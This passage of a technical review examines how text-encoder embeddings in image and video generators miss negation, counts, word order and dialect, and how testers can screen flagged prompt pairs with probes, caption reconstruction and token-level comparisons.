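| "a cat that is not yawning" | 7.8% | 19.4% |
| "two cats" | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

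The low scores for negation, numbers and spatial relations match MultiMon's list of failures. But the scores count only exact matches, which is a harsh standard. Given CLIP's embedding of "three shrimps", the language model wrote "three of shrimp", which counts as an error even though the number is right. It also added details to simple prompts, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", which helps explain why prompts like "a cat" scored only 33%, far below prompts like "an orange cat".

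Kamath and colleagues then tested whether reconstruction predicts CLIP's performance with images. They used pairs of images whose captions differed by one word, such as "before" and "after", and counted a success if CLIP chose the right image for both captions. When the language model had reconstructed at least one of the two captions incorrectly, CLIP failed on 96% of the pairs. When both reconstructions were correct, it still failed on 59%. They conclude that recovering a detail from the text embedding is necessary but not sufficient for matching it to an image. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since CLIP succeeded on 4% of the pairs with a reconstruction error. The test also used CLIP's similarity scores, and a generator could make better use of the same embeddings.

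### Objects in the middle of a prompt

A detail's position in the prompt also affects how well the encoder records it. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari et al., 2025) compared captions that list four objects with captions that name only one. In OpenAI's CLIP, the single-object caption with the closest embedding named the first of the four objects about half the time and the last only 7% of the time. Two sentence encoders trained without images slightly favoured the last object over the first. The researchers suggest that CLIP learns its bias toward the first object from its training data, where captions tend to mention large objects first.

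Caption embeddings still hold some information about later objects, however. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* reports how well classifiers could name the object at each position from the embedding of the whole caption. For CLIP ViT-L/14 and lists of five everyday objects, accuracy was 86% for the first object, 22%, 19% and 28% for the next three, and 68% for the last. Guessing among the 72 possible objects would give about 1%. A classifier that knew the three middle objects but not their order would be right a third of the time, so lost order could explain much of the drop, but not all of it.

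Longer text before a detail can have a similar effect. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that retrieval got worse for CLIP and several of its successors when image captions were preceded by copies of the sentence "This is a photo." A probe that reads "few" and "many" correctly in five-word prompts may therefore fail when the same words come at the end of a long description.

### Why the results are compatible

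Using embeddings with 768 numbers in both cases, the probes were right nearly every time for captions about two objects with different colours, but the language model reproduced only 23.6% of comparable prompts. Much of this gap arises because the language model's task is harder. The probe has to pick one of a few colours for an object the researchers have already named. The language model has to get all four words right, such as "orange", "cat", "brown" and "dog", with many animals and adjectives to choose from. If it got each word right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce 24% of the prompts.

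The probes were also trained on exactly the kind of captions they were tested on, while the language model learned from ordinary web captions. A generator is more like the language model, because it learns from a broad collection of captions and has to draw everything in the prompt at once. But it has advantages over the language model, since it trains on far more examples and often receives token embeddings.

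Neither a successful probe nor a failed reconstruction shows what a particular generator does with a difference between embeddings. The probe shows only that a generator could learn to use the difference, and the failed reconstruction shows only that the difference is hard to recover without special training.

Experiments with generators confirm that the distance between two embeddings is a poor guide to how much the pictures will differ. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, blocked selected words in the first attention layer of CLIP's text encoder, so that the layer could not use them when processing other words. Blocking function words moved the embedding 8.4 times as far as blocking an attribute such as a colour, but it raised the share of pictures that lacked the requested detail by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 58.5 for blocking the attribute.

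They also moved the embeddings of requested objects and attributes by a fixed distance in different directions. Moving them towards the direction that all CLIP embeddings share raised the share of missing details from 27.3% to 35.7%, and moving them away from it lowered the share to 22.3%. Random directions made almost no difference. Two pairs of prompts with the same cosine similarity can therefore pose very different risks, depending on the direction in which their embeddings differ.

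A generator can also fail to use information that the encoder provides. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) kept the text encoders frozen and added a training objective that pushes the generator's internal vectors towards those of a separate image encoder. The generators then scored higher on a test of objects, colours, counts and positions, with the largest gains for attributes, spatial relations and scenes with several objects. Since the encoders didn't change, at least some of the earlier errors must have come from the generators.

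### Screening flagged pairs before generating

A tester can use probes and reconstruction to sort flagged pairs by how likely they are to be false alarms. For a known type of failure, such as confusing "few" with "many", a linear probe is the simpler choice:

1. Write several hundred pairs about different objects, and embed them with the generator's own text encoder.
2. Train a linear probe to tell "few" prompts from "many" prompts, using only some of the objects.
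3. Test it on the remaining objects, with prompts as long and as complicated as the flagged ones.
4. Apply the probe to both prompts of each flagged pair, and generate pictures first for the pairs that it can't tell apart.

Testing the probe on objects absent from its training prompts is essential, because with 768 numbers per embedding, a linear probe can usually separate up to 769 training prompts perfectly even if their labels are random. The tester also needs a control, such as probes trained on shuffled labels or on an encoder known to lack the information.

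Reconstruction suits pairs that don't belong to a known type, because one language model, trained once for each encoder, can handle any prompt. Asking for an exact copy is unnecessarily strict. It is better to measure whether the language model finds each prompt more probable given its own embedding than given the other one. For prompts x and y and encoder f:

D = log P(x | f(x)) − log P(x | f(y)) + log P(y | f(y)) − log P(y | f(x))

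P(x | f(y)) is the probability that the language model writes x when it receives the embedding of y. D is exactly 0 if the embeddings are identical and positive if the language model can distinguish them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may write "a dog chasing a cat" just because it is the more common phrase. D reduces this problem because the phrase appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which cancels out a general bias toward it. D also responds to differences in wording that don't affect the picture, so it works best when the prompts differ only in the words that change the meaning.

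Both tests should use the embeddings that the generator receives, but they are less informative when these are token embeddings. The vectors at the positions of "few" and "many" will nearly always differ recognizably, so almost every pair will pass. The tester can instead apply the probe to the vector for "cups" to check whether the encoder has connected the quantifier to the noun. Even a failure there is not conclusive, because some generators can combine the words themselves with little context from the encoder.

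There is some evidence that measurements of text embeddings can predict wrong pictures. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, fitted a simple model that predicts a prompt's embedding from the embeddings of its parts, such as "blue", "pizza" and "a studio photo of". They measured the relative error of the prediction:

R = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the real embedding and ĥ the predicted one. An index based mainly on this error gave a higher score to a picture with a wrong attribute than to one with the right attribute 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. For attributes on the wrong object, the figure was 85%. The researchers deliberately made half of the 432 prompts unusual, so part of this success may come from recognizing rare combinations. Their full index also includes attention measurements from inside the model, and only the part based on R is available before generation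 starts. They didn't test pairs of contradictory prompts, so a screen for flagged pairs would need checking against generated pictures.

Testers should use the reconstruction test's results to decide which pairs to check first, not which to discard. Suppose half of 100 flagged pairs pass the test, and a generator fails as often as CLIP did in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. About 48 of the 50 pairs that didn't pass would be real failures, but so would about 30 of the 50 that passed. Discarding the pairs that passed would miss 38% of the failures. Testers can estimate how many failures are among the pairs that passed by checking a random sample of them.

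If a pair passes the screen but the pictures are wrong, the fault is more likely in the generator, and replacing the encoder may not help. If a pair doesn't pass, the encoder is the first thing to check, but changing its output may not be enough to fix the pictures. Wu and Summa trained small add-ons that moved the embeddings of unusual prompts closer to the pattern of ordinary ones. This reduced the prediction error, but the colours in their test pictures stayed the same or got worse.

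## Applying the method to generators with newer text encoders

MultiMon compares pooled embeddings from a single CLIP encoder, but many current generators receive other vectors. Some combine CLIP with T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and others use a large language model alone. This changes which vectors a tester has to compare.

### What current generators receive

| System | Text encoder | What reaches the generator |
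|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL and two versions of CLIP | Token embeddings from all three, plus a pooled embedding from each CLIP |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL and CLIP | Token embeddings from T5, plus a pooled embedding from CLIP |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Qwen3, a language model | Token embeddings from several layers |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images | Token embeddings of the prompt, without those of a fixed instruction |
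| SeFi-Image | Qwen3-VL | Token embeddings from several layers |

Spingarn and colleagues name the encoders of the first three systems. *SeFi-Image* (2026), the developers' own paper, says its system uses several layers in a similar way to FLUX.2. It justifies using a language model by saying that such models understand counting, spatial relations and scenes with several objects, all of which CLIP had trouble with in 2023. But the choice of language model matters. In *i1* (2026), which presents a fully open image model, generators with Qwen3-VL scored lower than those with T5Gemma, a newer relative of T5. Using the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL instead of the 2-billion-parameter one made almost no difference.

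Video generators have changed in a similar way. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) trains its video models on token embeddings from both T5-XXL and CLIP, joined into one sequence, as part of what it calls a standard recipe. In Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the model adds encoding that accounts for the shapes of written characters. *VTR-Bench* (2026), an October test of writing in generated videos, still included that model among its open systems, alongside Wan2.2, LTX-2.3 and MiniMax H3.

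CLIP is still sometimes used as the only text encoder. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses a multilingual version, on the grounds that image prompts are rarely long or complicated and that CLIP, like the generator, is trained on pairs of images and text.

Much less is known about closed systems. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), but outsiders can't access the vectors inside its models. When a company publishes a model's weights, a tester can usually inspect the encoder directly. MiniMax published the weights of its image generator H3-Image, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights* (2026).

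### Extracting the right vectors

FLUX.1 has two encoders, T5 and CLIP, so a tester could adjust each similarity for that encoder's typical level, then score each pair of prompts by the lower of the two. This score is only a rough guide, because the generator may largely ignore the encoder that gives the two prompts distinct embeddings.

A language model also produces a different set of vectors at every layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained 27 image generators with 12 text encoders. The usual choice, the last layer, gave worse results than an average over all layers. *GRAN-TED* (2025) writes this average as

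c = (1/N) · Σ LayerNorm(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the output of layer i, N is the number of layers, and LayerNorm rescales each vector so that layers with large values don't dominate the average. If a generator uses this average, it may receive different inputs for two prompts even when their last-layer outputs are similar.

Text placed around the prompt also affects the prompt's vectors. Qwen-Image precedes the prompt with an instruction to describe details such as colour, quantity and spatial relationships. It then discards the instruction's vectors, but the instruction has already affected the prompt's vectors. A tester who encodes the prompt alone therefore gets different vectors from those the generator uses.

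Fixed template text after the prompt can contain information about the prompt, because each token's embedding in such a language model depends on the tokens before it. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which mainly studies the Qwen-Image family, argues that these seemingly empty template tokens store meaning. If the generator receives them, the tester should include them in the comparison.

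### Prompt rewriting

*Lens* (2026) describes an image model with a separate component, the Reasoner, that expands vague requests into detailed prompts before they reach the text encoder. The model's developers can replace the Reasoner without retraining the generator, so the system's failures can change even when its encoder and generator stay the same.

A rewriter might describe both "few cups" and "many cups" as "several cups". It might also add a wooden table to one prompt and a glass table to the other, which would move the embeddings apart for a reason unrelated to the number of cups.

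A tester who can see the rewritten prompts can rewrite each original several times, then compare the average similarity between versions of the same prompt with the average similarity between versions of different prompts. If both averages are 0.80, the difference between the original prompts has no visible effect on the similarities, even though no two embeddings are nearly identical. If the averages are 0.80 and 0.65, some difference remains after rewriting, though not necessarily the one that matters. No one appears to have tested how well this suggested check predicts wrong pictures.

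### One network for text and images

In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens exchange information in both directions inside the generator (*Generative Models*, 2026), so the prompt's vectors keep changing as the image develops. The argument for erroneous agreement still holds for identical embeddings, but the generator has more opportunity to amplify a small difference between two embeddings.

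Other models have no obvious boundary between encoder and generator. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, describes Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, which produces pictures one token at a time, as a language model writes text. If one network handles both the prompt and the picture, each new image token can draw on the prompt's vectors at every layer. There is then no single embedding to compare, and two prompts whose vectors are similar at one layer may differ at the next.

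With access to such a model's probabilities, a tester could instead ask how much the prompt affects a given picture. For prompts x and y and a picture z made from x, the measure would be

log P(z | x) − log P(z | y)

A value near zero means that the model assigns the picture about the same likelihood under both prompts. One picture isn't enough, because it may fit both prompts, but a value near zero for many pictures from each prompt would show that the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. This test is also only a proposal, and it loses the method's main advantage because it requires generating the pictures first.

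### Running MultiMon on T5

Tong and colleagues themselves tested whether their method works beyond CLIP. They repeated the scan with T5 as the target encoder and again used GPT-4 to name the types of failure and write new pairs. GPT-4 named eight types:

- time of day, such as sunrise and midnight
- negation and opposites
- homonyms, such as "orange" the colour and "orange" the fruit
- comparatives and superlatives
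- real and hypothetical situations
- implicit and explicit statements
- pronouns, such as "he" and "they"
- who does what to whom

The average success rate was 77.3%, compared with 71% for the 14 types found with CLIP. This doesn't show that T5 is worse, because the researchers don't report a similarity threshold for T5, and CLIP's 0.88 doesn't carry over to other encoders. They also don't say how they compared T5's sequences of token embeddings.

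The team reports that two of the types, pronouns and "temporal differences", don't occur with CLIP. The second label is confusing because the CLIP list also includes it, but there it refers to past, present and future, while for T5 it refers to the time of day. As evidence, the paper shows prompts that failed on DeepFloyd, an image generator that uses T5, but not on Stable Diffusion XL. These are selected examples without a failure rate, so they show that such cases exist, but not that CLIP-based systems generally handle pronouns and times of day better.

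The description of comparatives and superlatives also seems to contain a copying error. It repeats the wording of a spatial failure from the self-driving experiment, about following a truck closely or at a safe distance. At least one of the eight types is therefore hard to interpret, and a tester using the list would have to write new pairs and check them.

### CLIP's prompts on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3

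In another experiment, Tong and colleagues tested 27 prompts found with CLIP on DeepFloyd and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder they describe as proprietary. By their manual count, 70.8% failed on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3.

Neither percentage can come from one judgement per prompt, because 19 failures out of 27 would be 70.4% and 18 would be 66.7%. The DALL-E 3 result must combine at least 75 judgements, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 69.3%. The paper doesn't explain the figures, but the researchers probably generated several images per prompt, had several people label each image, or both. For example, 153 failures in 216 judgements (eight per prompt) would give 70.8%, and 131 in 189 (seven per prompt) would give 69.3%, though other combinations also fit.

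Repeated judgements don't make up for the small number of prompts. The 27 prompts weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would have been about 17 percentage points. The experiment also has no baseline of ordinary prompts. Some prompts are hard to judge, such as "a slightly tall building", which almost any picture of a building could satisfy.

The experiment shows that replacing CLIP was not enough to fix many of these prompts. Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training data share blind spots. The generators could also be responsible. Another of the 27 prompts describes a woman proposing to a man, and photographs of this are probably rare in the generators' training data too. DALL-E 3 may use a modified version of T5, in which case the two systems are not independent tests of what happens without CLIP.

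### Removing context from the embeddings

Spingarn and colleagues tested how much a generator relies on the encoder to interpret a prompt. They replaced each token's vector with an average of that token's vectors in unrelated sentences. In "a red cube", the vector for "red" becomes an average over sentences about other red things. The average still represents the word "red" but contains almost nothing about the cube.

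They collected these averages from two large sets of image captions. If a token appeared fewer than ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more sentences containing it. They created three versions of each prompt's embedding:

1. **Bag of tokens:** each token's average over sentences in which it appears anywhere. This version can't distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", because both consist of the tokens "house" and "work".
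2. **Bag of words:** the same, but the tokens of a split word are averaged only over sentences that contain the whole word.
3. **Bag of position-tagged words:** the average also includes only sentences where the word is at the same position as in the prompt. This version can distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box", although no vector says which box is white.

The researchers gave these embeddings to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 [klein] 4B without retraining any of them. The prompts came from MS-COCO and from the benchmarks DrawBench, GenEval and DPG, which has 1,065 long, detailed prompts. The vision-language model Gemma-3 compared each picture with one made from the full embedding. The table shows the non-inferiority rate, the percentage of comparisons in which Gemma-3 did not prefer the picture from the full embedding.

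| Generator | Version | DrawBench | GenEval | MS-COCO | DPG (long prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Tokens | 42.3 | 43.9 | 46.4 | 9.2 |
| | Words | 59.2 | 68.7 | 50.0 | 16.6 |
| | Words with positions | 62.7 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 47.2 |
| FLUX.1 | Tokens | 39.2 | 52.9 | 55.1 | 10.7 |
| | Words | 41.4 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 19.4 |
| | Words with positions | 55.9 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 57.0 |
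| FLUX.2 | Tokens | 31.0 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 7.1 |
| | Words | 40.8 | 44.0 | 56.8 | 13.8 |
| | Words with positions | 54.0 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 41.5 |

For short prompts, words and their positions were enough in most comparisons. For long prompts, two of the three generators usually did worse without context, and position mattered far more. This may be because long prompts mention many objects and properties, so the generator has more ways to combine them wrongly.

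A high non-inferiority rate doesn't mean the pictures are correct, because Gemma-3 was instructed to report no clear difference if both were poor. Two equally wrong pictures therefore count in favour of the simplified embedding. On GenEval, Gemma-3 preferred FLUX.2's picture from the full embedding 33.1% of the time and the one from words with positions only 3.1% of the time. For Stable Diffusion 3, the split was much closer, at 31.4% to 26.5%.

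GenEval's own scoring, which checks the objects in each picture, shows the same contrast. Without context, the overall score fell only from 66.0 to 63.9 for Stable Diffusion 3 and rose from 70.4 to 70.7 for FLUX.1. For FLUX.2, it fell from 82.3 to 71.3, and the score for drawing two requested objects fell from 92.7 to 58.9. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that generators often don't use the encoder's richer information, but FLUX.2, the only one of the three that relies on a large language model, clearly uses some of it.

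A small human study gave broadly similar results. Twenty-five participants compared pictures for 30 DrawBench prompts and 30 GenEval prompts, and saw no significant difference in 63% of DrawBench cases and 60% of GenEval cases. They agreed with Gemma-3 61% to 62% of the time and with one another 67% to 73% of the time, so Gemma-3 was a somewhat less reliable judge than another person.

The older generators behaved very differently. On DrawBench, the non-inferiority rate for words with positions was 4% for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both are U-Nets, an earlier network type that receives the prompt through cross-attention, whereas the three newer generators are transformers. To separate the network's effect from the encoder's, the researchers trained a small U-Net and a small transformer on pictures of two coloured shapes, using the same T5 encoder for both. The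 transformer reached 67.6% and the U-Net 26.3%.

Joint attention is a plausible explanation because it lets the text tokens exchange information inside the generator, so the network can connect "white" with the right "box" itself. But the pictures from the two older systems didn't match the prompts at all and resembled one another. The averaged vectors may have been too unlike anything these systems had seen in training. If so, the rates near zero overstate how much the older systems depend on context.

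### What this means for whole-prompt similarity

At least three of the four generators in MultiMon's labelling study were U-Nets. If a newer generator infers sentence structure from individual words and their positions, the similarity between two whole-prompt embeddings predicts its errors less well, and pairs that differ only in word order are especially likely to be false alarms.

FLUX.1's GenEval score for object positions was only 31.6 with the full embeddings and 36.3 with embeddings that kept only the words and their positions. Since removing the context didn't lower the score, most of these errors probably come from the generator.

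The experiment shows that generators can often manage without context, but it doesn't show that they ignore context when they have it. If the encoder links "white" to the wrong box, the generator might follow that mistake. FLUX.2's results also suggest that the encoder may matter more in some systems with large language models. The experiment also leaves open whether the finding applies to negation, MultiMon's most reliable failure, because neither DrawBench nor GenEval has a category for it. Whole-prompt similarity may still be useful for finding negation failures, but a tester would have to check that for each generator.

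### Comparing token embeddings

Comparing the prompts token by token preserves more of what the generator receives. The tester can compare the vectors at each position, or match each vector in one prompt with the most similar vector in the other. Before either comparison, the tester can centre the vectors by subtracting the direction they all share.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose every token vector has length 1, and half of its squared length is common to all tokens, 40% depends on the word and 10% depends on the position. If any two different parts are at right angles, the similarity of two tokens is the sum of the shares they have in common: 0.9 for the same word at different positions (0.5 + 0.4), 0.6 for different words at the same position (0.5 + 0.1) and 0.5 if both differ.

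The table compares "cat chases dog" with its reversal, "dog chases cat", and with "the cat chases dog", which means the same as the first prompt. The position-by-position rows use only the first three tokens of the longer prompt.

| Method | "dog chases cat" | "the cat chases dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Average each prompt's vectors, then compare | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Position by position | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Best match for each word | 0.93 | 0.90 |
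| Position by position, after centring | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Best match, after centring | 0.87 | 0.80 |

For the reversal, the position-by-position score is about 0.73, the average of 0.6 for "cat" and "dog", 1 for "chases" and 0.6 for "dog" and "cat". Averaging the vectors first gives a score of exactly 1, because both prompts contain the same words and the same positions. A scan that used averages would therefore flag this pair, even though a generator that can use the position tags has enough information to draw the right animal in front.

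All five methods give the reversal a higher similarity score than the harmless extra word, so the tester still needs a reference model to judge meaning. Position-by-position comparison is most useful for prompts with the same number of tokens. If the lengths differ, the tester can first align the words the prompts share, as a diff tool does.

Best matching has a different advantage, which is that it ignores the order of the token vectors, as cross-attention does. Two prompts with exactly the same set of vectors would produce the same picture from the same noise. Token order can affect the picture only through position information that is in the vectors or that the generator adds. But real encoders do record position. Spingarn and colleagues took 230,000 tokens from MS-COCO captions and compared each with the average vectors for that token at every position. For most tokens, the closest average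 was the one for the correct position.

The evidence for these options is very uneven:

- **Pooled CLIP similarity:** tested against labelled pictures from 2023 generators, where higher similarity went with more failures.
- **Distance in a video model's own encoder:** tested by Kang and Zwicker on prompts and their simpler versions, with results close to guessing.
- **Cosine similarity between single tokens:** tested as a way to recover a word's position, but not to predict wrong pictures.
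- **Position-by-position, best-match and centred comparisons of whole prompts:** apparently untested as predictors of wrong pictures or videos.

A tester could compare the untested options on the same set of generated pictures with little extra work, because each option only requires a new calculation on embeddings the tester already has. The tester should group reversed prompts separately from prompts with a changed quantifier, since a method that works for word order may not work for "few" and "many".

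## Failures that similar pairs do not reveal, and other tests that need only the prompt

A search for similar pairs can find only errors in which the encoder treats two prompts alike, however the tester compares embeddings. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that other failures exist and suggest improving MultiMon by looking for them. Some of these failures come from the generator, some come from gaps in the search, and some involve no mismatch between the prompt and the output.

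### What the search misses

A generator can draw a prompt wrongly even when the encoder clearly separates it from others. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how information moves through a diffusion model, describes a prompt for an empty room where the part of the network that handles text represented the emptiness correctly, but the picture did not show it. The model also kept drawing round wheels when the prompt asked for something else. The paper attributes this to the text having less influence in later denoising steps, perhaps too little to overcome a strong tendency to draw the usual image. These are two selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. A pair such as "an empty room" and "a furnished room" could have low similarity, in which case comparing their embeddings would not flag it.

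A prompt may also have no close neighbour in the corpus. For example, Wu and Summa note that a model may draw the wrong material for "a glass cat", but a collection of everyday captions is unlikely to contain that prompt or another sentence with nearly the same embedding. Writing new pairs helps in some cases, as it did for Pokémon Go, but not with a type of failure that no scraped pair illustrates. Caption reconstruction has an advantage here because it tests one prompt at a time.

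The program also misses a failure when the encoder and the reference model both rate two different prompts as similar, such as a sky with clouds and a sky without, because it drops the pair as a paraphrase. A tester can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the dropped pairs with the highest encoder similarity. If 10 of 200 call for different pictures, about 5% of such pairs are failures the program missed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%.

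Finally, an output can match its prompt and still be objectionable. Suppose "a doctor" and "a male doctor" have identical embeddings, and the system always draws a male doctor. Every picture is correct for both prompts, so the share that suits both is 1, and the inequality for erroneous agreement does not guarantee any errors. The stereotype can be seen only by looking at many pictures of "a doctor". A convincing picture of a real politician in handcuffs could likewise be harmful because it follows the prompt so well.

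### Prompts with the same meaning and distant embeddings

Reversing the comparison finds another kind of fault, in which two prompts mean the same but have very different embeddings. One wording may then give a much worse picture than the other. With f as the target encoder and g as the reference model, the program looks for pairs with the lowest value of

cos(f(x), f(y)), subject to cos(g(x), g(y)) > τ′

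The cutoff τ′ has to be high, perhaps 0.95, because the two prompts should now be paraphrases.

A flagged pair is weaker evidence of an error than in MultiMon, because two different pictures of the same scene can both be right. Let L again limit how much the probability of any set of pictures changes per unit of distance. Since the same pictures are correct for both prompts, their error rates satisfy

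|err₁ − err₂| ≤ L‖a − b‖

The system will therefore handle two wordings about equally well, or equally badly, if their embeddings are close. It may handle them differently if the embeddings are far apart, but distance alone doesn't prove that anything goes wrong.

The reference model's mistakes also have a different effect in the reversed search. If the reference model doesn't distinguish the two skies but the encoder does, the search flags the pair even though the encoder is right. A person or a language model should therefore confirm that the two prompts mean the same thing.

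### Misspelled and altered prompts

A program can also search for the small change to a prompt that moves its embedding furthest. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding five characters to a prompt, using only the text encoder for the search. They then generated ten pictures for each of 20 prompts and used CLIP's image-text similarity to measure how well the pictures matched the original prompt.

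The average score was 0.277 for unaltered prompts, 0.271 with five random characters and 0.203 with characters chosen by the best of three search methods. Random characters therefore did little damage. The drop to 0.203 was large, at more than three times the standard deviation of the unaltered scores, but the test was small and the generator is now obsolete.

Two years later, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP text encoders to resist such changes. For each caption x, their training reduces the largest value of

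‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖²

over versions x′ that differ from x by one character. Here f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. In practice, a fast search finds a damaging x′ instead of checking every version. The training used 80,000 captions.

The new encoder is trained to reproduce the old encoder's embeddings, so the generator doesn't need retraining when the new encoder replaces the old one. This training also makes the new encoder unlikely to fix erroneous agreement. If the old encoder gave "few" and "many" nearly the same vector, the new one learns to do so too.

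The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on MS-COCO captions. A search chose the most damaging characters for each encoder separately. The picture score is 100 times the similarity between the picture and the original caption, measured with another version of CLIP.

| Characters changed | Embedding similarity, original encoder | Picture score, original encoder | Embedding similarity, robust encoder | Picture score, robust encoder |
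|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.5 | – | 31.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 27.5 | 0.87 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.73 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 17.4 | 0.49 | 20.3 |

With one changed character, the robust encoder kept the embeddings much closer together, but the pictures' score rose by only half a point, and it fell by about as much on unaltered prompts. The benefit was clearer with two changed characters. In SDXL, the robust encoder raised that score from 24.7 to 27.1 and barely lowered the score on unaltered prompts. Ordinary typing errors are probably less harmful than these worst-case changes.

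The researchers also had to make sure that an altered prompt kept its meaning. Changing one letter turns "bear" into "beer", and then a picture of a beer is correct. They therefore excluded changes that introduced a new English word. The strongest training reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 72.6% with this rule and to 65.5% without it. Training without the rule also pulled the embeddings of ten different ImageNet categories closer together.

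This side effect is a good reason to run the original and reversed tests together. An encoder that gave every prompt the same vector would pass the reversed test perfectly, but its embeddings could not distinguish any two prompts.

### Everyday rewordings

Most users don't add damaging characters to their prompts, but they do use synonyms and leave out punctuation. Tran and Rossetto applied changes like these to 190 video-search queries and compared seven CLIP-style encoders. Each encoder ranked about a million video frames by similarity to the original query, then by similarity to the altered one. Instability measures how much the two rankings differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

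The estimated baseline instability was 0.568. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results most, even though the meaning stayed the same. Reducing a query to its keywords or nouns also had a large effect, and shuffling those words added comparatively little further change. An encoder built on a large language model performed better than the others on paraphrases but poorly on queries without grammatical structure.

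They also calculated a brittleness index, which relates instability to how far the embedding moved:

B = log(instability × D / d)

Here d is the distance between the original and altered queries, and D is the average distance between different queries. Brittleness was highest for trivial changes such as punctuation. A reversed search that ranks rewordings by distance alone would therefore put these changes near the bottom.

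Some of this brittleness may come from the measure. Among a million frames, many have almost equal scores, so a tiny movement can reorder them, and dividing by a tiny d then gives a high index. The new ranking may also be just as good as the old one. A generator doesn't rank frames, so these results identify rewordings worth testing but don't predict how much the generated pictures will change.

Dialect words provide more direct evidence about generators. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "eggplant" and the Indian English "brinjal". Two speakers of the dialect had to confirm that the prompts in each pair meant the same thing and that the dialect version was unambiguous. The benchmark has about 4,200 prompts. The table shows the percentage drop in human ratings when the dialect word replaced the Standard American one.

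| System | Short prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 36.4% | 23.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 26.6% | 12.2% |
| DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| gpt-image-1 | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | 48.2% | 32.7% |

More context helped every system, presumably because the other words hint at the meaning of the unfamiliar one. British English caused much smaller losses than Indian or Chicano English in most systems. Zhou and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder to recognize the dialect words, which raised the system's performance on five dialects to match its performance on Standard American English. The encoder was therefore a major source of the problem in that system. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether embedding distance predicts which dialect prompts fail, but their checked pairs would suit such a test.

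### Predicting how well a prompt will turn out

A tester can also train a model to estimate, from a single prompt alone, how well a particular generator will draw it. Poesina, Costache and colleagues (2024), in *PQPP*, built a benchmark for this from 10,000 varied MS-COCO captions and the 200 DrawBench prompts. They generated two pictures per prompt with SDXL and two with GLIDE, an older diffusion model. At least three people rated each picture 2 if it showed more than half of the concepts in the prompt, 1 if it showed fewer, 0 if it was unrelated and −1 if it had obvious defects.

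The table shows the correlation between each predictor's estimates and the human ratings on 2,080 test prompts.

| Predictor | GLIDE | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the prompt | −0.090 | −0.105 |
| BERT, which reads only the prompt | 0.566 | 0.281 |
| BERT trained on the other generator's ratings | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| A CLIP model that also sees the pictures | 0.649 | 0.380 |

BERT's estimates account for about 32% of the variation in GLIDE's ratings but only 8% in SDXL's. SDXL's ratings seem hard to predict in general, since even the model given the pictures scored only 0.380.

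A weak predictor can still help a tester find more of the difficult prompts, though it can't show that any one prompt will fail. If scores and estimates follow a bell curve, the tenth of prompts with the lowest estimates would have scores averaging about one standard deviation below the mean for GLIDE and half a standard deviation below it for SDXL.

The rating scale is a bigger limitation for the failures that MultiMon targets. If the prompt asks for a table with few cups, a picture of a table crowded with cups probably shows more than half of the concepts and gets the top score. PQPP therefore can't show whether a predictor detects errors in quantifiers or negation.

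Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve PAINE*, report stronger results with a different target. They generated 20 pictures for each of 5,000 user prompts on each of four generators, then scored the pictures with PickScore, a model that estimates human preferences. Their predictor normally uses both the generator's token embeddings and the starting noise. With the noise information switched off, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.74 with each prompt's average PickScore.

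Averaging over 20 pictures instead of two makes the target less noisy, but this probably explains only part of the improvement over PQPP. If the scores of two pictures from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a perfect predictor's correlation with the average score would be at most 0.82 with two pictures and 0.98 with 20. The choice of target probably matters more. PickScore may give higher scores to certain subjects or styles, and a predictor can learn that pattern without learning which prompts the generator gets wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no large human study to check this.

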